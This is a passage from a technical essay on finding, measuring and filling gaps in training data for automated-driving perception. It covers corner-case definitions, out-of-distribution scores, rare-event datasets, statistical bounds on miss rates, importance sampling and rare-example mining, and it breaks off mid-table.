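*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input, together with its correct label, whose probability under the training data is close to zero. Snow is a corner case for a model trained without snow, but stops being one once the training data includes it. A child running out from behind a parked car may be dangerous without being a corner case for perception, if the data has plenty of similar scenes. More commonly, the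 term means a situation that people consider rare or difficult, and researchers have classified such cases by example. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one such classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some level 3 systems drive only in traffic jams.

One method distinguishes new objects in a familiar scene from changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. For whole-image changes, it passes every training image through the network and averages each feature over the image, which gives one list of numbers per image. It then scores a new image either by its distance to the 50th nearest training image, or by how likely its features are under a Gaussian mixture, a smooth probability distribution fitted to the training features.

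Schmidt and colleagues tested this with a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather, and tested whether the scores could separate ordinary Cityscapes images from others. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50. The last two columns use a simpler measure, the uncertainty of the networks U3HS and Prior2Former averaged over the pixels.

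| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian mixture | Uncertainty, U3HS | Uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| A2D2, a smaller change of setting | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| ACDC, with fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 98.9 | 99.1 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 85.1 | 84.5 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

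The two feature methods work far better than average uncertainty. U3HS usually gave lower uncertainty for images of Indian roads than for the familiar images, so a developer can't find gaps in coverage just by looking for images with high uncertainty.

The near-perfect scores may partly reflect differences between cameras, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest. The added fog is a cleaner test because it changes only the visibility. The mixture method scored 67.8 at the lightest of three fog levels and 98.5 at the thickest. Prior2Former's segmentation score, which measures how well its labelled regions match the true ones, was 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the thickest, so light fog also did less damage. The mixture method therefore mostly missed the fog that did the least damage, though three levels of artificial fog are too few to establish a general rule.

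Because this method averages over the whole image, small objects barely affect the score. Schmidt and colleagues also added white patches to images, and could not reliably detect patches smaller than about 0.7% of the image. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, that is a square about 120 pixels wide. A cyclist 40 pixels wide and 80 high covers only 0.15%, so even a very unusual bicycle might leave the score unchanged.

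The framework finds new objects by using the uncertainty at each pixel instead of an average. Schmidt and colleagues show the networks picking out a frisbee and a bear, and they measured performance on small obstacles in the road. At a setting that finds 95% of the obstacle pixels, the lightest fog raised U3HS's false-alarm rate from 26% to 45%, while Prior2Former's stayed at about 16%. None of these tests measures how well the method finds unusual cyclists or damaged signs.

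Feature distance also depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned to represent cargo bikes and ordinary bicycles with similar features, cargo bikes will appear to be covered even if the training data contains only ordinary bicycles.

### SCOUT

Tagging a whole fleet's recordings is expensive, whether people or large models do it. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method developed at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. It tags each scene with the types of traffic conflict it contains, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path. The types come from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded ordinary people's driving.

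Yildiz and colleagues started with 90,000 scenes from Nuro's fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long. A mostly automated program designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them for 68 types of conflict. The researchers used 8,000 of those to adapt a vision-language model and kept 2,000 for testing. The adapted model then labelled the other 80,000 scenes, and SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce those labels. SCOUT uses features that the car's perception software has already computed instead of processing the video itself.

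| Method | F1 score on the 2,000 test scenes | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |
| Simple statistical classifier on the same features | 0.58 | 2.4 seconds |

The F1 score combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real, and a perfect score is 1. At these speeds, labeling all 90,000 scenes on one graphics processor would take about 72 days with the large model and less than 8 days with SCOUT. A person takes 10 to 15 minutes per scene.

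SCOUT is accurate enough to show which common conflicts a dataset lacks, but its counts need correcting. It found 72% of the conflicts that involved a turning vehicle, so a type of conflict that seems rare in the dataset may just be hard for SCOUT to recognise. The large model's errors are also concentrated in certain scenes. All its labels were right in 76.2% of the test scenes, and 84.5% of its labels were right overall, which implies that only about a third of its labels were right in the remaining scenes. A few badly labelled scenes can therefore distort the counts for many rare conflicts.

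The test labels came mostly from the automated program, although Yildiz and colleagues treat them as human labels, so the scores largely measure agreement with that program. All the scenes came from one company's cars. The 68 types describe how road users' paths conflict rather than light, clothing or kind of bicycle, so a developer could have plenty of examples of every type and still have no cyclists on unlit roads.

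### What public datasets count as rare

Researchers have published several datasets of rare driving situations. Whether a developer can use one to test what its training data covers depends on how the dataset's makers decided what was rare.

For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) selected objects that were both risky and new. Each object had to block the car's path, or be about to, and either belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual member of a common one. For the largest of their three source datasets, which has a million scenes, they grouped lidar points into objects, removed background such as buildings, and then removed everything that an existing detector recognised. This left a tenth of the scenes, which people then checked. The final dataset has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects, most of them traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

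Xu and colleagues instead defined rare events by writing rules for categories such as construction zones and cyclists, and used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for particular unusual objects. The cyclist rules cover groups of cyclists and riders who lose control nearby. To show that the resulting scenes were unusual, they had Gemini rate scenes from several datasets for rarity. Those ratings are a model's judgement and don't measure how often the scenes occur.

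KITScenes LongTail, the dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Its makers picked out accidents, road closures and bad weather, and added situations uncommon in nuScenes, such as overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour (nuScenes contains no driving above about 60). But nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, at times and places its makers chose, so a situation that is rare in it may not be rare on German roads.

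The table applies each team's stated criteria to four encounters.

| Encounter | CODA | Waymo end-to-end dataset | KITScenes LongTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog crossing the road by day | Yes | Yes | Only if picked by hand |
| Cyclist losing control by day | Only if she looks unusual | Yes | Only if picked by hand |
| Ordinary cyclist on a clear night | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Stop sign behind a branch by day | No, it doesn't block the road | Only with a difficult interaction | Only if picked by hand |

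None of the three is a good test of hidden stop signs. CODA also has few scenes at night (9%) or in rain (4%). Only CODA measures detection directly. The other two score the path that a system plans, so a good score doesn't show which signs or cyclists the system detected.

### Gaps that the counts can hide

The counts can look complete even when the attribute list leaves out something that matters. A list of light, weather and type of road user puts a pedestrian wearing reflective strips in the same slice as one dressed in black. Yet in IIHS tests on a lit road, two of the cars slowed only for the pedestrian in black. Engineers can find missing attributes by looking for what the missed encounters in a well-covered slice have in common. They can also examine encounters whose features are far from the rest of their slice. Neither method measures how much is still missing. For that, engineers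 need a statistical estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next encounter is of a kind not yet recorded.

Automatic tags create a less obvious gap, because the tagging software may miss the same objects as the detector. The rules that Xu and colleagues used depend on automatic detection, tracking and prediction, so no rule about cyclists could select a scene if the software never detected a cyclist in it. Their reviewers checked only the scenes the search returned, so they could remove wrong selections but could not find cyclists in the rest of the recordings. SCOUT has a similar weakness, since it relies on the car's own perception features. Its scenes also came from a search for events such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, which may miss cyclists the car failed to detect because the car may not brake for them.

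Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from lidar points, which can reveal an object whatever its class. They tested their automatic search on unusual objects that people had picked out by hand. When a match required the search's box and the human one to overlap by at least half, the search found 24% of the medium-sized objects and 45% of the large ones, while an ordinary detector found 7% and 8%. With a looser standard for a match, the search found 40% and 64%, so it still missed many of the objects. To measure what a tagging program misses, reviewers need to watch randomly chosen raw video without the program's boxes on the screen, since the boxes draw attention to what it has already found.

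Training and test data from the same streets can also make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a fleet passes each junction 20 times, and engineers randomly assign 80% of the recordings to training and 20% to testing. The chance that a junction in the test set has no recordings in the training set is 0.2¹⁹, or practically zero. The model may then recognise a half-hidden stop sign because it has learned that corner, but miss a similar sign in the next town. Engineers can prevent this overlap by putting all recordings from the same place in the same set. Xu and colleagues put some cities only in their test set, so part of their test measures performance in new places. Signs and roadworks change over time, so engineers should also test on later recordings.

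### Good coverage and poor detection

Even accurate counts measure only what went into training, not how well a detector performs. The detector CenterPoint, for example, did badly on bicycles in nuScenes but about as well on cyclists as on vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, although bicycles and cyclists are both rare classes.

A well-covered slice can have a low detection rate for several reasons. People may have labelled the objects inconsistently, or the developer may have shrunk the images until a distant sign was only a few pixels wide. The camera may not have collected enough light from a cyclist on a dark road. More recordings of the same kind would not correct any of these faults.

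Engineers need two figures for every slice: the number of separate encounters in the training data and the share of encounters the model detects in a separate test set. If a slice has many training encounters but a low detection rate, they should look for a fault in the labels, sensors or software before collecting more data. If it has few training encounters but a high detection rate, the model may have learned enough from similar situations. However, the test set probably has few examples of that slice too, and a model that detects all ten cyclists in a test could still miss one in five on the road.

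## How to estimate the risk from cases too rare to test

When a slice of the test data contains few encounters, the measured miss rate can be far from the true one. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 40 cyclists at night. The observed miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of 40 cyclists would produce two or more misses only about 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 17% would produce two or fewer just as rarely.

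More data reduces the uncertainty in a detector's miss rate slowly. If the detector misses 20 cyclists out of 400, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3% to 8%. Ten times as many encounters, with the same share missed, would make the interval a little under a third as wide.

Small slices also make it hard to tell whether an update worked. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% and a new release leaves it unchanged. The release will still detect all 40 cyclists in about one test out of eight, and the team may think it fixed the problem. Chance alone can also make equally reliable slices look different. If 100 slices of 40 encounters all have a true miss rate of 5%, about 13 will show no misses and about five will show five or more misses. Engineers should therefore retest the worst slices on new encounters before looking for a cause.

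### When a test finds no misses

A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time.

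One miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A team that finds one miss, corrects it and reports the remaining encounters as a test with no misses breaks the rule, because the corrected software wasn't tested on those encounters.

Running the corrected software on the same encounters doesn't solve this either. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find. Once engineers have tuned the software to a set of encounters, those encounters no longer represent the road, so the rule of three no longer applies.

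#### Repeated frames and streets

The n in the formula counts encounters, because frames from the same encounter are not independent. If a car approaches 30 stop signs and records 20 frames of each without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%, not the 0.5% that 600 independent frames would give.

Streets cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a fleet makes 3,000 approaches without a miss, 100 at each of 30 junctions. If the outcome depends entirely on the junction, the fleet has only 30 independent results and the bound is again about 10%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. Between these extremes, a common approximation estimates the number of independent results by dividing the number of approaches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of approaches per junction and ρ is the correlation between approaches to the same junction. With ρ = 0.1, the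 3,000 approaches are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1%.

Engineers can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because every junction has the same result. They have to estimate it from an earlier test that included misses, or use the number of junctions instead.

Official examples make the same assumption of independence. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in cars even when no part is broken, includes a calculation of how far to test-drive an automatic braking system. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that the calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which requires events to be independent and their expected number to grow in proportion to the sample size.

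### Estimating the missing mass

Confidence intervals apply to situations that someone thought to test. For situations nobody has recorded, the Good-Turing estimate uses the number of types that appear exactly once in the data to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the types that don't appear at all.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters, and 120 types of encounter appear exactly once. If one encounter is removed at random, its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of those 120, so the chance is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%. The next encounter on the road is in practically the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new type is also about 1.2%. If another 50 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.5%.

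A developer can check the estimate against new recordings. The next 1,000 encounters should include about 12 of new types, and a much higher number would show a problem with the data or the assumptions.

The estimate mainly assumes that past and future encounters are independent draws from the same kind of driving, so it doesn't apply to a city the fleet has never visited. Duplicate records make the estimate too low. If the fleet stores every encounter twice, no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, although the data contain nothing new. Tagging errors can make it too high. If wrong tags turn 50 ordinary encounters into types that don't exist, 50 of the 120 types are spurious.

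The estimate also depends on how engineers divide encounters into types. The table shows invented counts for the same 10,000 encounters under four definitions of a type.

| Attributes that define a type | Types seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Road user | 0 | 0% |
| Road user, light and weather | 120 | 1.2% |
| The same, plus clothing, road layout and whatever blocks the view | 2,500 | 25% |
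| Every visible detail | 10,000 | 100% |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A definition of a type is useful if a detector that handles one example of the type will probably handle the others. A missing mass of 1.2% means little unless the developer also publishes the list of attributes.

New types can cause a large share of the misses even when they are a small share of encounters. Suppose the detector misses 10% of encounters with new types and 0.1% of the rest. If the missing mass is 1.2%, the overall miss rate is about 0.22%, and new types account for more than half of the misses.

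### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns deaths. In 2016, when Google's self-driving project had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. The two researchers, at the US research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ, so

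n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the probability of driving one mile without a death (R) is 0.9999999891. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (n) without a death to show with 95% confidence (C) that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

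That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, and (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to set a first upper bound on the injury rate.

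Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 200 times Google's total at the time of the RAND calculation. The figure was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July.

This doesn't mean that Waymo has completed the test that Kalra and Paddock described, because the miles were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Leaving this death out because the Waymo car was hit from behind would mean taking similar deaths out of the human figure too,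 which would lower the benchmark and raise the required distance again.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's miles span many software releases and several cities. Its August 2025 release changed how the cars behaved around school buses, so the millions of miles driven before it were no evidence about the new behaviour. As of September 2026, Waymo did not have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

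For injuries, the mileage is enough to conclude that Waymo's vehicles have fewer crashes that injure cyclists than human drivers would. Waymo counts nine such crashes, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. A count of nine has a 95% interval of about 4 to 17, well below 65. That interval leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark, which Waymo raised to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 44, still far above 17. But the result covers all cyclists together, so it is little help in estimating the risk to rare kinds, such as riders with trailers.

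### Light and heavy tails

Driving more miles also lets a developer find and correct rare failures. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. In his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two fleets that both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The surprises come from 100 kinds of event in one fleet and from 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer, in the other. Both fleets drive a billion miles, and engineers then fix every kind of surprise that occurred. The table shows the results for both fleets and for a mixture.

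| | Light tail | Heavy tail | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 | 50 common, 50,000 rare |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion | 100 million or 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Practically all | About 1,000 | All 50 common, about 500 rare |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | More than 20 billion | 1.01 million | 2.02 million |

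With the heavy tail, about 1,000 corrections make the car only 1% safer. To halve the risk, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles, or almost 350 years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026. The mixture is perhaps the most misleading case for a developer, because fixes halve the risk at first and then progress almost stops.

The Good-Turing estimate can help distinguish these cases. With the heavy tail, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next surprise is new is about 99%. With the light tail it is close to zero, and with the mixture it is about 50%. This chance is also the share of the original risk that remains after the fixes. A developer who keeps a complete log of surprises can therefore estimate how much fixing them will improve safety.

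Nobody has established how heavy the real tail is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he is more pessimistic and argues that there are too many rare cases to catch them all, partly because ordinary things can combine in new ways. For example, a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks much like a worker holding a movable one, but the car should respond differently. Koopman argues from examples like this and does not measure the tail.

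The table also assumes that each fix corrects only one kind of surprise. If training on one strange bicycle helps the detector recognise 50 others, the tail is lighter in practice than a list of strange bicycles suggests. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to correct even the failure it targeted. A car can also reduce the risk by slowing down for anything unfamiliar, even if it can't recognise the object. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) reaches this conclusion and adds that the car then needs a way to detect that it is facing a surprise.

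### Testing dangerous situations more often

Estimating the probability of rare events also takes many runs in simulation. If a collision happens once in a million simulated encounters, engineers need about 96 million runs to estimate its probability to within 20%, because that precision requires about 96 collisions, just as it required 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous situations affects training as well as testing. A network learns by averaging the corrections suggested by many examples. If only one example in a million contains information about a dangerous situation, noise from the others can obscure it. Liu and Feng show that the variance of the average can be a million times higher than if training used only the informative examples. Their proof assumes that the corrections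 are equally noisy in ordinary and dangerous scenes, which they consider most plausible early in training. They also point out that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what the car did right.

Engineers can estimate the risk from situations too rare to test by using importance sampling. They make the dangerous situation more common in the simulation, then correct for this by weighting each run by the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

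Suppose one cyclist in 1,000 swerves in front of the car, and engineers raise this to one in two in simulation. They run 10,000 simulations, of which 5,000 include a swerve and 100 of those end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the extra swerves. The estimated collision probability is therefore 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 50,000 encounters. Without the change, producing 100 collisions would take about 5 million runs, 500 times as many.

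Real gains are often smaller, because engineers don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) uses a method that searches for dangerous situations automatically. In a highway scenario, it was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation.

Complex scenes are a further obstacle. If changing the behaviour of one road user raises the variance of the estimate by 25%, changing 20 road users independently raises it by a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87. The weights can then add more variance than they remove. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods work only on short scenes with few road users.

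#### When the model is wrong

The weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are. If one cyclist in 200 really swerves, the collision probability in the example is one in 10,000, five times the estimate. The 95% interval doesn't account for this error. With 100 collisions, it extends about 20% either side of the estimate, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong number. Engineers can at least recalculate the weights with several plausible swerve rates, without new simulations, and report the range of collision probabilities.

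Leaving a situation out of the simulation distorts the risk estimate more, because reweighting the results can't correct for it. If the simulation contains no bicycle trailers, the estimate leaves out the risk of hitting one. If it gives the planner perfect detections, the estimate leaves out crashes caused by missed detections.

The method relies most on behaviour models for rare behaviour, which is where they are weakest. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recorded driving often contains only typical behaviour. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even when fitted to real data. They attribute this largely to how the models represent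 the tail of the distribution, and propose using a shifted power law instead.

An invented example shows how much the curve matters. Two models both give a 1% probability that a cyclist swerves by more than half a metre. In one, the probability falls tenfold with every further 25 centimetres, while in the other it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance. For swerves of more than 75 centimetres, the models give 0.1% and 0.2%, which are too close to distinguish with data from 1,000 cyclists. For swerves of more than 1.5 metres, they give one in a million and about one in 8,000.

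### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they offer another way to estimate the collision rate. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose that in a million encounters, this time falls below 1.5 seconds in 1,000, below 1 second in 100 and below half a second in 10. The count drops tenfold with each half second, so a simple extrapolation to zero gives one collision per million encounters.

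Extreme value theory replaces this guess with a family of curves for the tail of a distribution, which researchers fit to the most extreme observations. The extrapolation still magnifies small errors. The count of 10 could easily have been 5 or 18, and those counts give about one collision in 4 million encounters or three in a million, a thirteenfold difference.

Recent studies apply the theory to recordings from automated vehicles. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used such data in 2025 to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) extended the method to whole road corridors, and its model also includes near misses with roadside infrastructure, according to the review. These models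 estimate crash risk on a stretch of road, not how often a detector misses a cyclist there.

To validate such a model, researchers have to compare its predictions with real crashes, preferably on roads they left out of the fitting. They need many roads, because even if a model predicts four crashes on one corridor and four happen, the true rate could still be anywhere between about one and ten. Betschinske and colleagues assessed proposals for reducing road-test mileage and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. They concluded that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads.

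Even a thousand near misses in which the car braked late provide little evidence of how often it fails to detect a cyclist. The extrapolation treats a collision as a more extreme near miss, in which the car braked a little later, but a car that never detects the cyclist may not brake at all. The car's own records also leave out near misses with cyclists it never detected.

Cameras outside the car can record these near misses. The 2026 review describes two studies that applied extreme value theory to conflicts filmed by drones and fixed traffic cameras. Such studies would still not count a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction, since there is nobody to collide with. To count those cases, engineers have to compare the car's route with a reliable map of the signs and check where it failed to stop.

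## How to add missing cases, and what the additions achieve

Once engineers know which cases a system misses, such as stop signs behind leaves, they can gather more examples of them and retrain the model. This helps only if the model failed because it had too few examples, so they should find the cause first.

### The collection loop

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described an early version of the process in a talk at the ScaledML conference in February 2020. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of the talk, Tesla's engineers knew that the company's driver assistance had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by foliage. Karpathy said they trained a rough detector for such signs, sent it to customers' cars, and collected the images it flagged from those cars. The talk shows how the method works, but it was not a controlled test of how many more signs the cars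 then recognised.

In general, the loop has six steps:

1. Engineers find a failure and describe it narrowly enough to search for, such as a stop sign with leaves over at least a quarter of its face.
2. They search stored recordings for similar scenes, or send the cars a trigger, which is a small program that saves a short clip whenever a set condition occurs.
3. People label the clips. They can use later frames, where the sign is clear, to label earlier ones where it is barely visible.
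4. Engineers set some of the new encounters aside for testing, add the rest to the training data and retrain the model.
5. They test the new model on the encounters they set aside, and on old cases that the previous model handled correctly.
6. They release the model, watch for further failures and start again.

A large fleet makes the second step fast. Suppose customers' cars approach 2 million stop signs a day, and leaves partly hide one sign in 1,000. A trigger that flags 30% of the hidden signs and 0.1% of the others sends back about 600 useful clips a day and 2,000 useless ones. The team has 10,000 useful clips after 17 days. But if each clip takes two minutes to check, checking a day's 2,600 clips takes about 87 hours.

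The useless clips only cost money. The 1,400 hidden signs a day that the trigger misses are a bigger problem, because they probably include the most heavily covered ones. A trigger trained on known examples tends to find more examples like them. Engineers can reduce this bias by adding a second trigger that doesn't depend on recognising the sign. For example, it could save a clip when the cameras detect no sign but the map shows a stop sign or the human driver stops at an empty junction.

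### Rare examples and hard examples

Choosing new training data by labelling whatever the detector gets wrong can waste most of the effort. Waymo researchers distinguish rare examples from hard ones in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. A cargo bike 15 metres away is rare if the training data contains few cargo bikes, and more examples should help. A cyclist 80 metres away behind a parked van is hard because the sensors record too little of her to show what she is, and adding similar recordings wouldn't help because they would be just as ambiguous.

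The researchers find rare objects in two ways. In the first, they run a trained detector over the recordings, fit a probability model to the features of the objects it detects, and select the least probable objects. In the second, they train five copies of the detector from different random starting points and select objects for which the copies' predictions differ. The predictions also differ for objects that are simply hard to detect, so the researchers drop any object that has 200 or fewer lidar points or is at least 50 metres away.

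To test this, they used labels for 10% of the Waymo Open Dataset's training recordings and hid the rest. Each selection method then chose 1,268 more tracked vehicles for people to label, about 3% of those remaining. Vehicles longer than 7 metres stood in for rare objects, and the table gives the retrained detector's average precision (AP) for them.

| How the extra vehicles were chosen | AP for vehicles over 7 metres |
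|---|---|
| At random | 35.5 |
| By the detector's errors | 34.1 |
| By rarity, using the probability model | 48.3 |

Choosing vehicles by error did no better than choosing at random, even though it used the hidden labels to find the errors. Long vehicles made up only 2.6% of the random choices, compared with 30.6% of the probability model's. The researchers also combined both rarity methods with a stronger program that labelled the remaining vehicles automatically. This raised the score for long vehicles from 43.6 with automatic labels alone to 57.1, which is the 31% improvement the paper reports.

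These results are for long vehicles in recordings. The researchers did not test cyclists or signs, and their filter for hard objects would need different settings for cyclists. Depending on the lidar, a cyclist seen from behind may return 200 points only when less than about 15 metres away, so with its current settings the filter would discard nearly every cyclist ahead of the car. Both methods also start from objects that a detector has found, so they can't select a cyclist that every copy of the detector misses.

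Some hard examples are solvable. The network that Zhu and colleagues designed for small objects recognised most of the small signs that a standard detector missed. Engineers should therefore check whether a higher resolution or a different network would help before they dismiss a case as too ambiguous.

### What each method costs

Collecting real recordings is only one way to give a model more practice with rare cases.

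| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting real recordings | Driving, uploading and labelling | The rarest cases hardly ever turn up |
| Oversampling: showing rare examples more often | Almost nothing | The model memorises the few examples it has |
| Reweighting the loss: making errors on rare examples count more | Almost nothing | Training becomes unstable, and wrong labels do more damage |
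| Image augmentation: altering existing images | Computing time | The changes are unrealistic or alter the meaning |
| Staged scenes | Staff, props and a closed road | The same few people and places appear every time |
| Simulation | Building scenes and behaviour models | The model learns how the simulator looks, not how the road looks |
| Generated video | Large computers, and checks on the output | The video doesn't match its labels |

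Oversampling and reweighting have almost the same effect on average. Suppose the training data has 100,000 encounters, of which 12 show a cyclist on an unlit road in rain, and the model learns from batches of 100. Only about one batch in 83 contains such a cyclist. Oversampling shows each of the 12 encounters a hundred times as often, which puts about one in every batch. Reweighting multiplies their errors by 100, which gives them the same total influence but concentrates it in large updates from about one batch in 83. Both methods still rely on the same 12 encounters, and a wrong label on any of them also counts a hundred times.

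Both methods require engineers to know which examples are rare. Engineers can set the weights for whole classes, such as cyclists, by counting labels. Cargo bikes labelled simply as bicycles aren't counted separately, so engineers first need attribute tags or a search for rare examples.

Augmentation suits conditions that change the whole image, such as darkness or blur, but it can introduce errors. Mirroring a street scene doubles the number of cyclists in the training data, but it turns a "left turn only" sign into a "right turn only" sign with the old label. If engineers paste a cargo bike into a photograph, the model may learn to recognise the edges of the pasted patch.

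Staging works well when the object is easy to borrow and the scene isn't dangerous. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on school bus lights in various patterns and conditions. Such recordings could help a car recognise when a bus's signals are active, but they would not correct the planning fault behind Waymo's recall. Waymo reported "material improvement" since its software update, while the district counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Neither the reported improvement nor the violation count isolates the effect of the new recordings.

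Nobody can stage a serious crash with real people, and waiting for one takes a long time. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) presents a collection of real crashes recorded by roadside cameras and lidars on a German motorway, but it has only ten sequences. DeepAccident, by contrast, has 691 simulated crashes, though Zimmer and colleagues consider its scenes unrealistic. A simulator can supply any number of crashes with exact labels, but engineers still have to test the trained model on real recordings.

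### Generating the missing camera views

Many rare events are recorded only by a single dashboard camera. A driving model that needs input from several cameras can't train on such a video directly. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator to add side and rear views that match the original video. The program first estimates how the car moved and works out where each missing camera would have pointed. The rare event is real, which removes one source of error, but the generator has to invent whatever the front camera didn't record. Training the generator took about 96 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors.

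To see whether this data improves driving, Liu and colleagues retrained Alpamayo R1, a model that takes in camera images and outputs the car's path. They tested it only in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real recordings in 3D. The test is closed-loop, meaning the model's driving determines what its cameras show next. The scores below are from AlpaSim, and higher is better.

| Additional training data | Complex intersections | Uncommon vehicles | Cyclists | Work zones | Average | Collision rate |
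|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.575 | 0.534 | 0.683 | 0.534 | 58.8% |
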